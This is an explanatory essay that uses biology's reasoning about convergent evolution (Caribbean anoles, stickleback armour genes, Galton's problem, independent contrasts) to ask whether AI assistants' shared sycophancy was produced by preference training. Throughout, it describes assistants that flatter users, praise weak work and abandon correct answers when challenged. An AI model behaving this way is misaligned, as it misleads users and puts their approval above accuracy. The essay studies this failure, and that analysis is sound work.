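# Convergent evolution and failures that recur across AI models

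## How biologists argue from convergence to adaptation

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lines of descent. Birds and bats both fly, for example, though their last common ancestor did not. Biologists since Darwin have treated such cases as evidence of natural selection. If distantly related animals with the same way of life evolved the same kind of body, their way of life probably helped shape it.

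A similar pattern appears among AI assistants, the conversational programs that companies build on large language models. Users of assistants from several companies have complained of flattery, such as praising a weak essay or giving up a correct answer once the user objects to it. Researchers call this failure sycophancy, which means favouring a user's stated view or self-image over accuracy or sound judgement. If the assistants of several companies all do this, that may be evidence that training selected for flattery. But biologists have had more than a century to find out how this kind of argument goes wrong, and most of the problems concern how many times the trait arose independently and what rewarded it each time.

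### Wings, eyes and the vocabulary

A lineage is an ancestor and its descendants. For AI systems, the ancestor is a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and the descendants are all the models that developers later train from it. Two lineages may share a trait because a common ancestor had it, which biologists call homology. Convergence is similarity that arose separately in each lineage. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, applies the word to all independently derived similarity, even when the lineages changed by the same genetic route. Some biologists call those cases "parallel evolution" instead, but they have never agreed on what makes two routes the same.

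The forelimbs of birds and bats are homologous, since both groups inherited them from four-limbed ancestors. As wings, however, they are convergent. A bat's wing is a membrane stretched across very long fingers, while a bird's is a row of feathers fixed to the forearm and a fused hand. Biologists therefore have to specify whether they mean the limb or its use in flight before they can say whether the trait was inherited or evolved independently.

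The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are a clearer case. Both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina, but the two groups' last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot. In vertebrates the nerve fibres leave from the front of the retina and have to pass back through it, which creates a blind spot, whereas in octopuses they leave from the back. This difference also suggests separate origins, because an inherited eye would probably have kept the inherited wiring.

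Leroi et al. (1994), in *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?*, begin with a causal definition of adaptation that the philosopher Elliott Sober gave in 1984. A trait is an adaptation for a task if it became common in a population because selection favoured it for helping with that task. A trait that is useful today is therefore not necessarily an adaptation for its current use. If it arose for one reason and later proved useful for something else, it is an exaptation. A trait that spread during selection is not necessarily an adaptation either, since it may have spread only because it accompanied another trait that selection favoured.

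Finally, constraint is a limit on which variants can arise. If a lineage can produce only a few forms, unrelated lineages with the same limit will often produce the same ones, whether or not selection favours them.

### The inference, step by step

Biologists infer that a pressure selected for a trait when several lineages facing a similar pressure all have the trait, none of them inherited it from a common source or copied it from another, and it appears more often than it would without the pressure. For AI models, a selection explanation is the claim that a trait is common because the training process, or the developers' choice of which versions to keep, favoured variants that had it.

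Sharks, tunas, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies, and all swim or swam fast. Losos asks, rhetorically, what process other than natural selection could have led to this. This is a good argument because the four groups started from such different bodies and because physics explains why streamlining helps. Spiny plants from the unrelated cactus and spurge families, which grow in deserts on different continents, are the same kind of evidence.

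The evidence for adaptation comes from convergence among species that live under similar selective conditions. Convergence alone, as Losos states, does not indicate adaptation. A researcher therefore also needs lineages that did not face the same pressure. If slow-moving bottom-dwellers were just as streamlined as tunas, the tuna's shape would be weak evidence of adaptation for speed. The equivalent for AI assistants would be models whose training never rewarded pleasing a user, and a survey that includes only commercial assistants has no such group.

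The lack of a match, on the other hand, is weak evidence against selection. Some burrowing rodents dig with their forelegs, others with their hind legs and others with their teeth. Selection for digging acted on all of them but left them looking different. Likewise, two companies could both reward pleasing the user, and one might get a model that praises everything while the other gets a model that never disagrees. A test for only one of these habits would not show that the two models were shaped by the same kind of reward.

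### Galton's problem

The best-known warning about assuming separate ancestry comes from anthropology. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", his term for customs that occur together more often than they would by chance. More than thirty of these peoples named parents after their child, so that a man became "father of Mary". Fourteen of them also required a husband to avoid his wife's relatives, while Tylor estimated that chance might have produced four.

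Tylor's table lists 53 peoples with the rule of avoidance for husbands. If the two customs were unrelated, about 30 × 53 / 350 peoples, or between four and five, should have had both. This is a null expectation, the amount of similarity to expect if the proposed cause were absent. Tylor found even more overlap, 22 peoples against an expected 11, between naming parents after the child and the husband's living with his wife's family. He hoped to infer from such recurrences causes "acting over the whole range of mankind".

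The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience when Tylor presented the work. His objection appeared in the same volume of the journal, under the title *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889). Peoples may share customs because one borrowed them from another, or because both inherited them from a common ancestor. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Galton regarded the customs in either case as copies of one original. If ten of Tylor's fourteen peoples had taken both customs together from one of the other four, he would have had only four independent cases, and a much weaker argument that either custom causes the other.

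Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem, and some researchers still overlook it. Several had reported that countries with more infectious disease have more authoritarian governments and more conformist cultures, and they proposed that disease favours customs that keep strangers away. Bromham and colleagues point out that leaving ancestry out of such an analysis means assuming that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. They reanalysed the published data for 50 states, taking account of which cultures are related and which are neighbours. The links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy, sexual attitudes and the number of languages then became weak or disappeared. Links with religiosity, traditionalism and collectivism were more robust, but parasites explained these no better than climate, population size or other measures of biodiversity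 did.

The same error was common in biology until the 1980s. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed how serious it can be with an invented example. Forty species form two groups of twenty close relatives, and two traits, such as brain size and body size, drift at random along the branches of the family tree. An analyst who treats the species as forty independent points finds a statistically significant relation between the traits, even though there is none within either group. The relation comes entirely from the difference between the two groups, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points. Felsenstein calculated that the data contain closer to three independent points than forty.

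Random sampling does not make related species independent data points. Felsenstein (1985) imagines two ancestral species that each leave a hundred nearly identical daughters. A researcher who picks fifty of the two hundred at random in effect has a sample of two, without knowing it. A survey of forty chatbots trained from two base models would have the same problem, however carefully the surveyors chose them. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit Felsenstein's article with forcing comparative biologists to consider family trees in their statistics, and biologists now routinely correct for ancestry where they know enough about it.

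Felsenstein allowed one exception. If a trait responds almost at once to current selection and keeps no trace of the past, then even related species provide independent evidence about the effects of their present environments. He doubted that this happens often. The exception is relevant to AI because a company can retrain a model in weeks, and one might argue that whatever an assistant inherited from its base model has been overwritten by the time anybody uses it. Bromham and colleagues address the same argument about human cultures, which can also change fast. They reply that the capacity for rapid change does not show that ancestry can be ignored. Researchers have to check whether relatives in fact resemble one another in the trait and, if they do, correct for it.

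### What an independent origin is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the count. Suppose that training which selects for flattery yields a flattering assistant with probability 0.8, and that training without such selection yields one with probability 0.2. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that selection was at work either in all the lineages under comparison or in none of them. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for each independent origin. Independent probabilities multiply, so five independent origins give

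(0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024,

or odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of selection.

If the five lineages inherited the flattery from one common source, the trait had to arise only once. The probability of seeing it in all five is then 0.8 with selection and 0.2 without it, so the evidence favours selection by 4 to 1. An observer who sees only five flattering assistants cannot tell whether the trait was inherited from a common source or arose independently in each lineage.

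The difference is large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 100 to 1 against selection for flattery. Five independent origins would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour, while five copies of one origin would leave them at 25 to 1 against. Real cases will often lie in between. If the five assistants belong to three families, and each family acquired the trait once, the likelihood ratio is 4³, or 64 to 1.

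Cases without the trait also count. An independent lineage that does not flatter has probability 0.2 under selection and 0.8 without it, so each one divides the odds in favor of selection by four. Three such lineages would reduce odds of 1,024 to 1 to 16 to 1. Counting only the assistants that flatter and leaving out the others will make the odds far too high.

The most worrying number is probably the 0.2, the null expectation, because nobody can look it up for AI models. If the true figure were 0.4, five independent origins would favour selection by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If it were 0.7, because models of this kind tend to flatter users no matter what one does to them, the ratio would be (0.8 / 0.7)⁵, or slightly less than 2 to 1, so even five correctly counted origins would be only weak evidence of selection.

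### Constraint, and causes that look alike from outside

There are well-understood ways for species to converge on a trait without it being an adaptation. The plainest example in Losos is DNA, where each position holds one of only four possible units, so two unrelated species whose DNA changes at the same position will often arrive at the same unit by luck. An example in anatomy is the number of toes on a salamander's foot, which depends partly on how many cells are in the bud from which the limb grows. When a species evolves a smaller body or larger cells, the bud has fewer cells, and in many species the foot has gone from five toes to four. This loss is convergent, but it could have happened many times without four toes ever being better than five.

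Random change can also produce convergence. In simulations by the biologist C. Tristan Stayton, which Losos cites, lineages that changed by chance alone converged at quite high rates. But convergence by chance should not line up with a particular environment, which is another reason to require that the trait match the circumstances.

Constraint and selection also act together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs evolved wings with different structures, but all three evolved them from forelimbs. No vertebrate has wings in addition to forelimbs, though having both might be useful. To find out whether a missing form is impossible or just disadvantageous, biologists look for it among rare individuals or try to breed it. For language models, the network's architecture and the way it splits text into pieces are plausible constraints. Either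 could make certain mistakes likely in every company's models even if training never rewarded them, though it is less obvious how either would produce flattery.

Leroi et al. raise a harder problem, which remains even when the origins are independent and constraint has been ruled out. They argue that many different mechanisms can produce any one pattern across species. Suppose two traits are correlated across species. Selection may have acted on only one of them, and the other changed because the same genes affect both. One trait may influence how the other develops. Or selection may have favoured each trait separately in the same environments, with no genetic connection between them. The species averages look the same in all three cases, and they don't show how the traits vary together within each population, which is the information needed to tell the cases apart.

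Fruit flies show that this is a practical worry. Several laboratories bred flies for the ability to lay eggs late in life. The resulting strains also lived longer, flew for longer and survived starvation and drying out better than ordinary flies. The experimenters know which trait they selected for only because they did the breeding. Someone who compared the strains without knowing their history might well conclude that they had been bred for long life or toughness.

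A company's model could acquire flattery in the same indirect way. Raters might prefer answers that are polite, confident, or on the user's side in a dispute, and the habit of praising bad work could come along with any of these. In the calculation above, "raters rewarded flattery" and "raters rewarded politeness, and flattery came with it" might both give a probability of 0.8. The ratio between them would then be 1, however many independent origins are counted. This matters because the remedy depends on what the raters rewarded.

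Leroi et al. concede that, in the best case, a pattern across species may be evidence that the environment caused a feature. The feature must have arisen many times independently and go closely with one environmental factor, which the researcher must have identified precisely. Their examples include the fringes on lizards' toes, which have evolved at least 26 times in seven families and generally go with the kind of ground the lizard runs on. They complain that most published studies fall well short of this standard. One well-known argument about climbing salamanders rested on a single change of foot structure and a single change of habit at the same place on the family tree. It also treated "climbing" as one environment, although the word covers many different physical demands. For AI models, "trained as an assistant" describes the environment at least as loosely.

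Losos is more hopeful. He holds that convergence among species in similar selective environments often results from natural selection, and he treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test by other means. The two positions are close in practice, because both lead biologists to measure selection directly. The biologist John Endler suspected that predators kept the guppies of Trinidad drab, so he moved some of the fish upstream to pools without predators. Their descendants quickly became more colourful. An easier test is to check whether the trait does what it is supposed to do. Webbed feet have evolved repeatedly in salamanders. They help some species cling to smooth wet surfaces, but in many others they do not, so clinging cannot be the general explanation. AI developers are better placed than most biologists to run such tests, because they can train the same base model twice, change the reward,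 and see whether the flattery changes with it.

### How an assistant is made, and what its makers share

To apply this reasoning to AI assistants, we need to know where selection could act as they are made. The first stage is pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust a large network so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. It can also produce flattery, since people flatter one another in writing.

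Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, comes next. Developers collect example prompts with good responses, written by people or generated by other models, and train the base model to imitate those responses. The model takes on the manner of an assistant at this stage. If the example responses open with a compliment, the model tends to do the same.

In preference training, people compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these judgements and use its scores as a reward for the assistant. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the assistant on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. Both methods make responses of the preferred kind more probable, and the arithmetic is fairly close to that of natural selection. If the people who compare responses like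 flattery, this stage can select for flattery in roughly Sober's sense.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts mathematics problems with known answers, or writes code that a program tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Flattery doesn't raise the score when a program checks the answer, although other bad habits may. The stages can overlap or repeat. At the end, somebody chooses which version to release, which is another round of selection that outsiders rarely see.

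The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen proposed in 1963 that a full account of an animal's behaviour must answer four questions: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Machine behaviour* (2019), proposed asking the same questions of machines. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also suggest that Tinbergen's questions may be relevant to people who work on AI, though they organise their own survey of methods differently. For flattery, the questions would be what happens inside the network when it flatters, at which stage of training the habit appears, what reward it brought at that stage, and which earlier model or data set it came from. Answering one question does not answer the others. A researcher could locate the part of the network that produces a compliment and still not know whether any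 reward in training had produced the behaviour.

The question about origins is harder to answer for AI models than for octopuses and vertebrates because AI companies have so much in common. Their models learn from much of the same public web text, so a habit that is common on the web can enter every lineage at the first stage of training. Most of the models use variants of one network architecture, the transformer, which is a possible source of constraint. Companies also buy example responses and preference judgements from outside suppliers, and two companies with the same supplier may rely on the same workers and the same instructions for what a good answer looks like. Finally, companies tune their models to do well on the same standard public tests, called benchmarks, so a benchmark that rewards a bad habit can encourage it in many companies' models.

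These items affect the count of independent origins in different ways. A shared benchmark works like a shared environment. If two models separately acquire a habit because the test rewards it, the habit has two origins under one pressure, which is what the biological argument requires. Shared data work more like a shared ancestor, and may reduce the two origins to one. Purchased preference judgements can work like a shared ancestor if the companies bought the same judgements, or like a shared environment if they hired different people with the same tastes.

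Companies also train on one another's outputs. Some do it deliberately, because answers from a strong model are a cheap way to improve a weaker one. Others do it by accident, because people post chatbot answers on the web and those answers end up in the next round of pretraining data. Biologists would call this lateral transfer, the passing of a trait between lineages other than by descent. Galton suspected that it had happened among Tylor's peoples. If a company fine-tunes its model on a rival's flattering answers, the survey will include two flattering assistants whose flattery has a single origin.

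## Two kinds of repeated evolution in lizards and sticklebacks

In a few cases of repeated evolution, biologists know roughly how many times a trait arose and something about why selection favoured it. On the larger Caribbean islands, lizards evolved the same handful of body forms separately on each island. In lakes and streams across the Northern Hemisphere, a small fish called the threespine stickleback repeatedly lost its armour, but nearly always through one gene variant that is far older than the lakes. Selection acted in both cases, but the lizards' body forms had many separate origins, while the fish's armour loss had very few.

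### The same lizards on four islands

Anoles are small, insect-eating lizards with sticky toe pads. On the four islands of the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico), several species often live side by side, each in its own part of the vegetation. Trunk–ground anoles sit head-down near the base of a tree and run after prey on long legs. Twig anoles are slender and creep on short legs. The other four of the six types specialise in grass and low bushes, the trunk, or the crown, which has both an ordinary type and a giant one. A twig anole from Jamaica looks and behaves much like one from Cuba.

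Each type might have evolved once and then reached the other islands, by rafting across the sea or walking over land that has since disappeared. The twig anoles of all four islands should then be close relatives. If twig anoles instead evolved separately on each island, their closest relatives should be other anoles on the same island. Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* by comparing more than 1,400 bases of mitochondrial DNA. With two possible exceptions, members of one type on different islands were not closely related. Six types could have arisen through as few as five changes from one type to another, but the best family tree required at least 17. The researchers could not rule out trees with 15 or 16 changes, but they ruled out all trees with fewer.

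The match between the islands is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass–bush anole, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has a trunk anole. Some specialists live on only one island, such as a Hispaniolan species that lives in leaf litter. The best-known example was long a group of snail-crushing, chameleon-like anoles on Cuba. Then The Varsity's *University of Toronto researchers discover novel anole lizard species* (2016) reported that a team led by the biologist Luke Mahler had discovered a similar lizard in the Dominican Republic. Other specialists that seem unique to one island may also have counterparts that nobody has found yet.

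Limited room to diversify may partly explain the gaps. *Evolutionary opportunity and the limits of community similarity* compares the anoles of Jamaica and Hispaniola at different elevations. The islands have similar lowland communities but different highland ones, because Jamaica has little high ground and few species evolved there. Losos and colleagues think competition explains why the same type has seldom evolved twice on one island, since the first lizards to occupy a habitat keep later ones out. A lineage can therefore lack a trait that would have helped it in its environment.

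### Ruling out luck

A hundred species form 4,950 pairs, and some of those pairs will look alike by chance. Ingram and Mahler (2013), in *SURFACE*, point out two further problems with starting from the famous types. Researchers may leave out species that fit no type, which exaggerates the convergence. And if they used leg length to define the types, it is circular to conclude that members of a type have similar legs.

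Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, avoided both problems by including most of the anole species in the Greater Antilles. They measured the bodies, limbs and toe pads of 100 of the 119 species, according to National Geographic's *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution* (2013). In one test, they matched each species with the most similar species on any other island. The average difference between the two was much smaller than in simulations of evolution by chance, according to Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), an account by one of the researchers.

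Their other test looked for shared optima, the body forms toward which selection seems to pull a lineage. The model behind it describes how a trait X, such as leg length, changes over time:

dX = α(θ − X) dt + σ dB

Here θ is the optimum, α is the rate at which the trait moves toward it, and σ dB is random change. Ingram and Mahler's program starts with one optimum for the whole family tree. It tries adding a new optimum on each branch in turn, keeps the one that most improves the fit, and repeats this until another optimum would not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Then it tries merging the optima. If two distant branches can share one without making the fit much worse, they count as convergent.

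The program finds some convergence even in data that contain none, so the researchers ran it on simulated data to see how much to expect. They found far more in the real anoles. In *World Congress Of Herpetology 7*, Losos (2012) noted of a talk about the method that many of the matches, though not all, corresponded to the traditional types. This agreement is good evidence that the types are real, because the program receives only a family tree and body measurements.

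A later analysis, *When adaptive radiations collide* (Patton, Harmon and colleagues, 2021), complicates the result by counting only the most extreme cases, the 1 per cent of species pairs that were most similar relative to what their ancestry predicted. By that standard, the Greater Antillean anoles had 1.14 times as many convergences as a neutral model predicts, which is no clear excess, while one group of mainland anoles had twice as many as predicted. Patton and colleagues suggest that island anoles of one type are convergent but often still quite distinct, so a strict threshold misses them. Whether the island anoles are exceptional therefore depends on how alike two species must be to count as convergent. Anyone who compares flattery across AI models will similarly have to decide how alike the models' behaviour must be to count.

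### Why a twig anole has short legs

Even a perfect family tree would not show why long legs are a disadvantage on a twig. To find out, Losos and his colleagues ran lizards along surfaces of different widths, as he describes in *Detective Work in the West Indies* (2007). They expected each species to run fastest on the width it uses in nature. Long-legged species ran fastest on broad surfaces and much slower on narrow ones. But short-legged species ran no faster on narrow surfaces than on broad ones, and long-legged lizards were at least as fast as them even on narrow surfaces. Since twig anoles had longer-legged ancestors, it was hard to see what they had gained from shorter legs.

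The researchers had also recorded how often the lizards stumbled. On narrow surfaces, one long-legged trunk–ground species had trouble in more than 75 per cent of trials, while the twig anoles were only slightly less sure-footed than on broad ones. Twig anoles rarely sprint in the wild. They creep up on motionless prey and try not to attract predators, so stumbling probably harms them more than slowness does. The first explanation was plausible but wrong, and studying more islands would not have exposed the mistake.

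Losos and his collaborators also looked for ongoing selection on leg length. They measured and marked the anoles on some tiny Bahamian islands, then released a larger, ground-dwelling predatory lizard on some of the islands and left the others alone. For the first six months, anoles with longer legs survived better on the islands with predators, presumably because they could run away. Then, as the survivors moved up into the bushes, selection favoured shorter legs. The two effects cancelled out over the full year, and hurricanes ended the experiment before anyone could see whether the population would evolve. The experiment shows that selection can act on leg length and reverse within months, but not that it produced the twig anoles.

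The perch a young anole grows up on affects the length of its legs, but this effect is a poor explanation for forms that recur so regularly. Anoles that Losos and colleagues raised on broad surfaces grew longer legs than those raised on narrow ones, but the difference was small compared with the differences between species. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis*, found that such growth responses varied from species to species and did not consistently help the lizards move.

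### A fish that kept losing its armour

Sticklebacks in the sea usually have a continuous row of 32 to 36 bony plates from head to tail. After the glaciers melted 10,000 to 20,000 years ago, marine fish colonised new lakes and streams, and in many of these their descendants have nine plates or fewer. The two forms differ so much that the naturalist Georges Cuvier classified them as separate species. This repeated change in separate lakes looks similar to the repeated evolution of anoles on separate islands.

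Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues (2005), in *Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles*, traced most of the difference in plates to one gene, Ectodysplasin (Eda). To check the gene's effect, they injected a working mouse version into embryos of low-plated fish. Three of the 14 fish that took it up grew extra plates, while none of 33 untreated siblings did.

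The team then sequenced Eda in 25 populations from around the Northern Hemisphere, 15 of them low-plated. The fish in 14 of those 15 carried closely related versions of the gene, which formed a single branch on the family tree of Eda sequences. The researchers used the number of differences between the low-plate and full-plate versions to estimate that the low-plate variant arose between two and ten million years ago, which makes it at least a hundred times older than the lakes.

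Colosimo and colleagues used 25 other genes, chosen at random, to test whether low-plated fish had evolved once and then spread around the world. On the tree from those genes, the fish grouped by region, so low-plated and fully plated fish from the Atlantic belonged together. The lake populations had arisen separately many times, although their Eda variant had a single origin.

Both findings make sense if the variant was already in the sea. Colosimo and colleagues looked for it in fully plated marine fish at two river mouths. The low-plate variant made up 8 of 218 copies of the gene in California (just under 4 per cent) and 1 of 604 in British Columbia (about 0.2 per cent). A fish with one copy usually keeps all or most of its plates, so the variant can persist in the sea with little visible effect. Biologists call this standing variation, meaning variants already present in a population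 before a new pressure acts on them.

### Measuring selection on the variant

The sequences show where the variant came from, but researchers had to watch it spread to see whether selection makes it common. In *Natural Selection on a Major Armor Gene in Threespine Stickleback*, Barrett, Rogers and Schluter (2008) moved marine fish that carried both versions of Eda into freshwater ponds and followed them for a generation. The low-plate version became more common. According to the UC Davis Fish Lab, fish with this version grew faster and were ready to breed sooner, perhaps because they spent less energy on bone. But the full-plate version seemed to do better early in life, which is hard to explain if fewer plates are simply an advantage in fresh water.

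Researchers introduced marine sticklebacks to two Alaskan lakes. The low-plate variant then rose from under 1 per cent to 59.7 per cent in nine years in Cheney Lake, and to 50.6 per cent in seven years in Scout Lake, according to *Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback*.

We can put a limit on how likely this would be by luck. If a variant has no effect on survival or reproduction, its frequency wanders at random, but its expected value stays where it started. The probability that it climbs from a frequency p to a frequency x is then at most p / x. For the two lakes, taking p as 0.01, this gives

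0.01 / 0.597 ≈ 0.017 and 0.01 / 0.506 ≈ 0.020.

If the lakes were independent and no new fish arrived, the probability of both rises is at most 0.017 × 0.020, or about 1 in 3,000.

The sticklebacks of Lake Constance in central Europe live in open water, as marine sticklebacks do, and selection there favours full armour. *The ectodysplasin-A receptor is a candidate gene for lateral plate number variation* reports that the low-plate variant is less common in them than in other freshwater populations. Fresh water alone therefore doesn't make the variant common, and how the fish live in it must also matter.

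Biologists still do not know what that something is. Colosimo and colleagues list low calcium, manoeuvrability, swimming performance and different predators as candidates. The plates may also be only part of what selection acted on. *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage* explains that the stretch of DNA that differs between marine and freshwater fish contains three genes, and that Eda also affects the lateral line (a sense organ) and how fish position themselves in a school. The evidence that selection favoured this piece of DNA is therefore much better than the evidence that it favoured having fewer plates.

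### New mutation, standing variation and gene flow

Geneticists distinguish three ways in which separate populations can evolve the same adaptive trait. A new mutation may arise in each population, or the populations may inherit the same variant from a shared ancestor as part of its standing variation. Migrants may also carry a variant from one population to another and breed there, which is called gene flow. In all three cases, selection can then make the variant common.

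The DNA around a variant helps to show whether populations inherited it from a shared source or acquired it through separate mutations. Separate mutations usually sit in different surrounding sequences and may themselves be different changes. A possible example is the population from Nakagawa Creek in Japan, the only low-plated one in the 2005 survey that did not fit the pattern. Its version of Eda falls outside the branch that the other low-plated fish share, and it has none of their changes to the Eda protein. Yet crosses with low-plated fish from Canada indicated that the same gene is responsible, so Colosimo and colleagues concluded that the Nakagawa population had acquired its own variant of Eda. Biologists later found that the Nakagawa fish and the other low-plated fish have the same change to one unit of the DNA that controls Eda, so either the same mutation happened twice or that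 one unit has a shared origin.

With standing variation, distant populations share both the variant and a stretch of DNA around it. The variant is older than the populations, and researchers should be able to find it at low frequency in the ancestral population or its nearest living equivalent. The shared stretch is usually short, because each generation shuffles DNA between chromosomes and gradually separates the variant from the DNA that originally surrounded it. Among low-plated sticklebacks, the stretch shared by all carriers is only about 16,000 base pairs long.

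Recent gene flow leaves longer shared stretches of DNA, because recombination has had less time to break them up, and it tends to link populations that are in contact. Large-scale migration also makes populations similar across many genes. Colosimo and colleagues looked for this similarity and did not find it.

The routes can also overlap. Freshwater and marine sticklebacks sometimes interbreed in coastal streams, and Colosimo and colleagues think this returns the low-plate variant to the sea, where it is available to the founders of the next lake population. Gene flow would then maintain the standing variation. The ancestor is usually gone, and Haenel, Roesti and colleagues (2019) note in *Predictable genome‐wide sorting of standing genetic variation during parallel adaptation* that without it, researchers often cannot tell where a variant came from or in which direction its frequency changed.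 Sticklebacks are an exception because marine fish much like the founders are still alive. When an AI company keeps its base model private, outside researchers lack the equivalent of that ancestor.

### Where a variant came from and why it spread

Among the 15 low-plated populations in the survey, the low-plate variant seems to have arisen at most twice, once for 14 of them and perhaps once more in Japan. The marine ancestors passed down a rare variant rather than a low-plated body, and inheritance alone predicts that the variant would have stayed rare in most lakes. Its rise in each lake is therefore a separate event that needs its own explanation. Applying Galton's objection mechanically would miss these separate events and count at most two pieces of evidence for selection.

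Shared ancestry can therefore explain where a variant came from without explaining why it became common, so it does not by itself refute selection. The earlier calculation counted five inherited copies of a trait as one origin, which is right if the ancestor already had the trait in full. If the trait was rare in the ancestor, the calculation should instead count how many times it independently became common.

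For AI models, standing variation is behaviour already within a base model's range. Suppose a base model flatters users in 3 per cent of its answers. Five companies each train an assistant from it, using their own raters, and all five assistants flatter users in 60 per cent of their answers. The flattery has one source, but five separate training runs each increased it, which is evidence about what the raters rewarded. If the base model had already flattered users in 60 per cent of its answers, there would be no increase to attribute to the raters. A survey of the finished assistants would show the same rate in both cases, so researchers also need to measure the base model.

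The rises must also be independent, which they would not be if the five companies had shared their preference judgements or copied one another's assistants. Biologists argue about independence too. *Reply to MacColl* responds to a suggestion that certain freshwater sticklebacks belong to two lineages, which would make their similarities much less informative. It cites a nearly star-shaped genomic family tree, in which the populations branch separately from a common centre, as expected if each diverged independently.

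Ancestry still explains part of the outcome. The evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter told National Geographic that the anoles are some of the best evidence that evolution repeats itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material". Sticklebacks in thousands of lakes might have adapted to fresh water in many different ways. So many did it through the same version of Eda partly because marine sticklebacks kept supplying it. Language models that learn from much of the same text may likewise start with a shared way of pleasing people. Selection could then explain why they all came to please their users, and the shared text could explain why they so often do it with flattery.

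## Family relations among language models

Biologists could count how many times the anoles' body forms and the sticklebacks' low-plate variant arose because they had family trees built from DNA. A tree also lets them test whether two traits go together across species without counting similarities inherited from a shared ancestor as independent evidence. To do the same for language models, researchers need to know which models descend from which, and several groups have tried to work this out from the models' outputs.

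### Comparing differences between relatives

The standard correction comes from the same 1985 article as Felsenstein's forty invented species. Two sister species share every change that happened before they split, so any difference between them must have arisen since then, independently of changes elsewhere in the tree. Felsenstein therefore analysed differences between relatives, called independent contrasts, instead of the species themselves.

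The older remedy was to keep one species from each group and discard the rest. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) reports that linguists did much the same with languages for four decades. The linguists had to leave out most documented languages and still could not be sure that the remaining ones were unrelated. Contrasts avoid this loss because every species contributes to at least one.

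Some differences are larger simply because the species have been apart for longer. Felsenstein assumed that traits drift at random, in a process called Brownian motion, so that the variance of a trait grows in proportion to time. If v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches that lead to two relatives, the variance of the difference between them is proportional to v₁ + v₂. Dividing by the square root of that sum puts all the differences on the same scale:

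contrast = (x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

Lewis (2007), in *comparative methods*, gives a small data set on which to try this:

| Species | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 122 |
| B | 33 | 124 |
| C | 18 | 126 |
| D | 22 | 128 |

If we treat the four species as independent points, X and Y have a correlation of −0.60. Now suppose that A and B are sisters, that C and D are sisters, that each species is on a branch of length 2, and that a branch of length 7 connects each pair to the common ancestor of all four. (These lengths are invented.) B exceeds A by 6 in X and by 2 in Y, and dividing these differences by √(2 + 2), which is 2, gives contrasts of 3 and 1. The same calculation for D and C gives 2 and 1.

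The last contrast is between the ancestors of the two pairs. We estimate each ancestor as the average of its two descendants, which gives X = 30 and Y = 123 for one and X = 20 and Y = 127 for the other. Because these are estimates, we add v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), here 1, to the length of each ancestor's branch. The contrasts are 10 / √(8 + 8) = 2.5 in X and −4 / √(8 + 8) = −1 in Y.

It is arbitrary whether we subtract A from B or B from A, so we measure the correlation of the contrasts around zero and not around their averages:

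(3 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 2.5 × 1) / √(19.25 × 3) ≈ +0.33

The correlation has changed sign because, in each pair of sister species, the one with more X also has more Y. The negative correlation came entirely from one old difference between the pairs. Three contrasts are far too few to establish a positive relation, but they show that there was never much evidence for a negative one. The same reversal could happen with four assistants built from two base models, if X were the amount of preference training and Y the rate of flattery.

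*CONTRAST* (Felsenstein 2004) describes a program that does these calculations for any data set that includes a tree and its branch lengths. Díaz-Uriarte and Garland simulated traits on trees of 15 and 49 species, then distorted the branch lengths before analysing the results. The distortions often made the method find relations that did not exist. For language models, even the unit of branch length is unclear, since one developer can change a model more in an afternoon than another does in a year.

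### How many models a survey contains

A simpler formula shows how little information a survey of related models may hold. Suppose that n models vary equally in how much they flatter, and that what they share gives any two of them a correlation of r. If the models were independent, the variance of their average would be the variance of one model divided by n. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the survey is worth only

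n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. Sixteen models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. More models of the same kind would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1 / r, which is 2 in this case. A correlation of 0.1 would leave 6.4 of the sixteen.

The illustrative calculation at the start multiplied the odds for selection by four for each independent origin. Sixteen origins would give odds of about 4 billion to 1. If we replace sixteen with 1.9, which is only a rough way to use the number, the odds are about 14 to 1.

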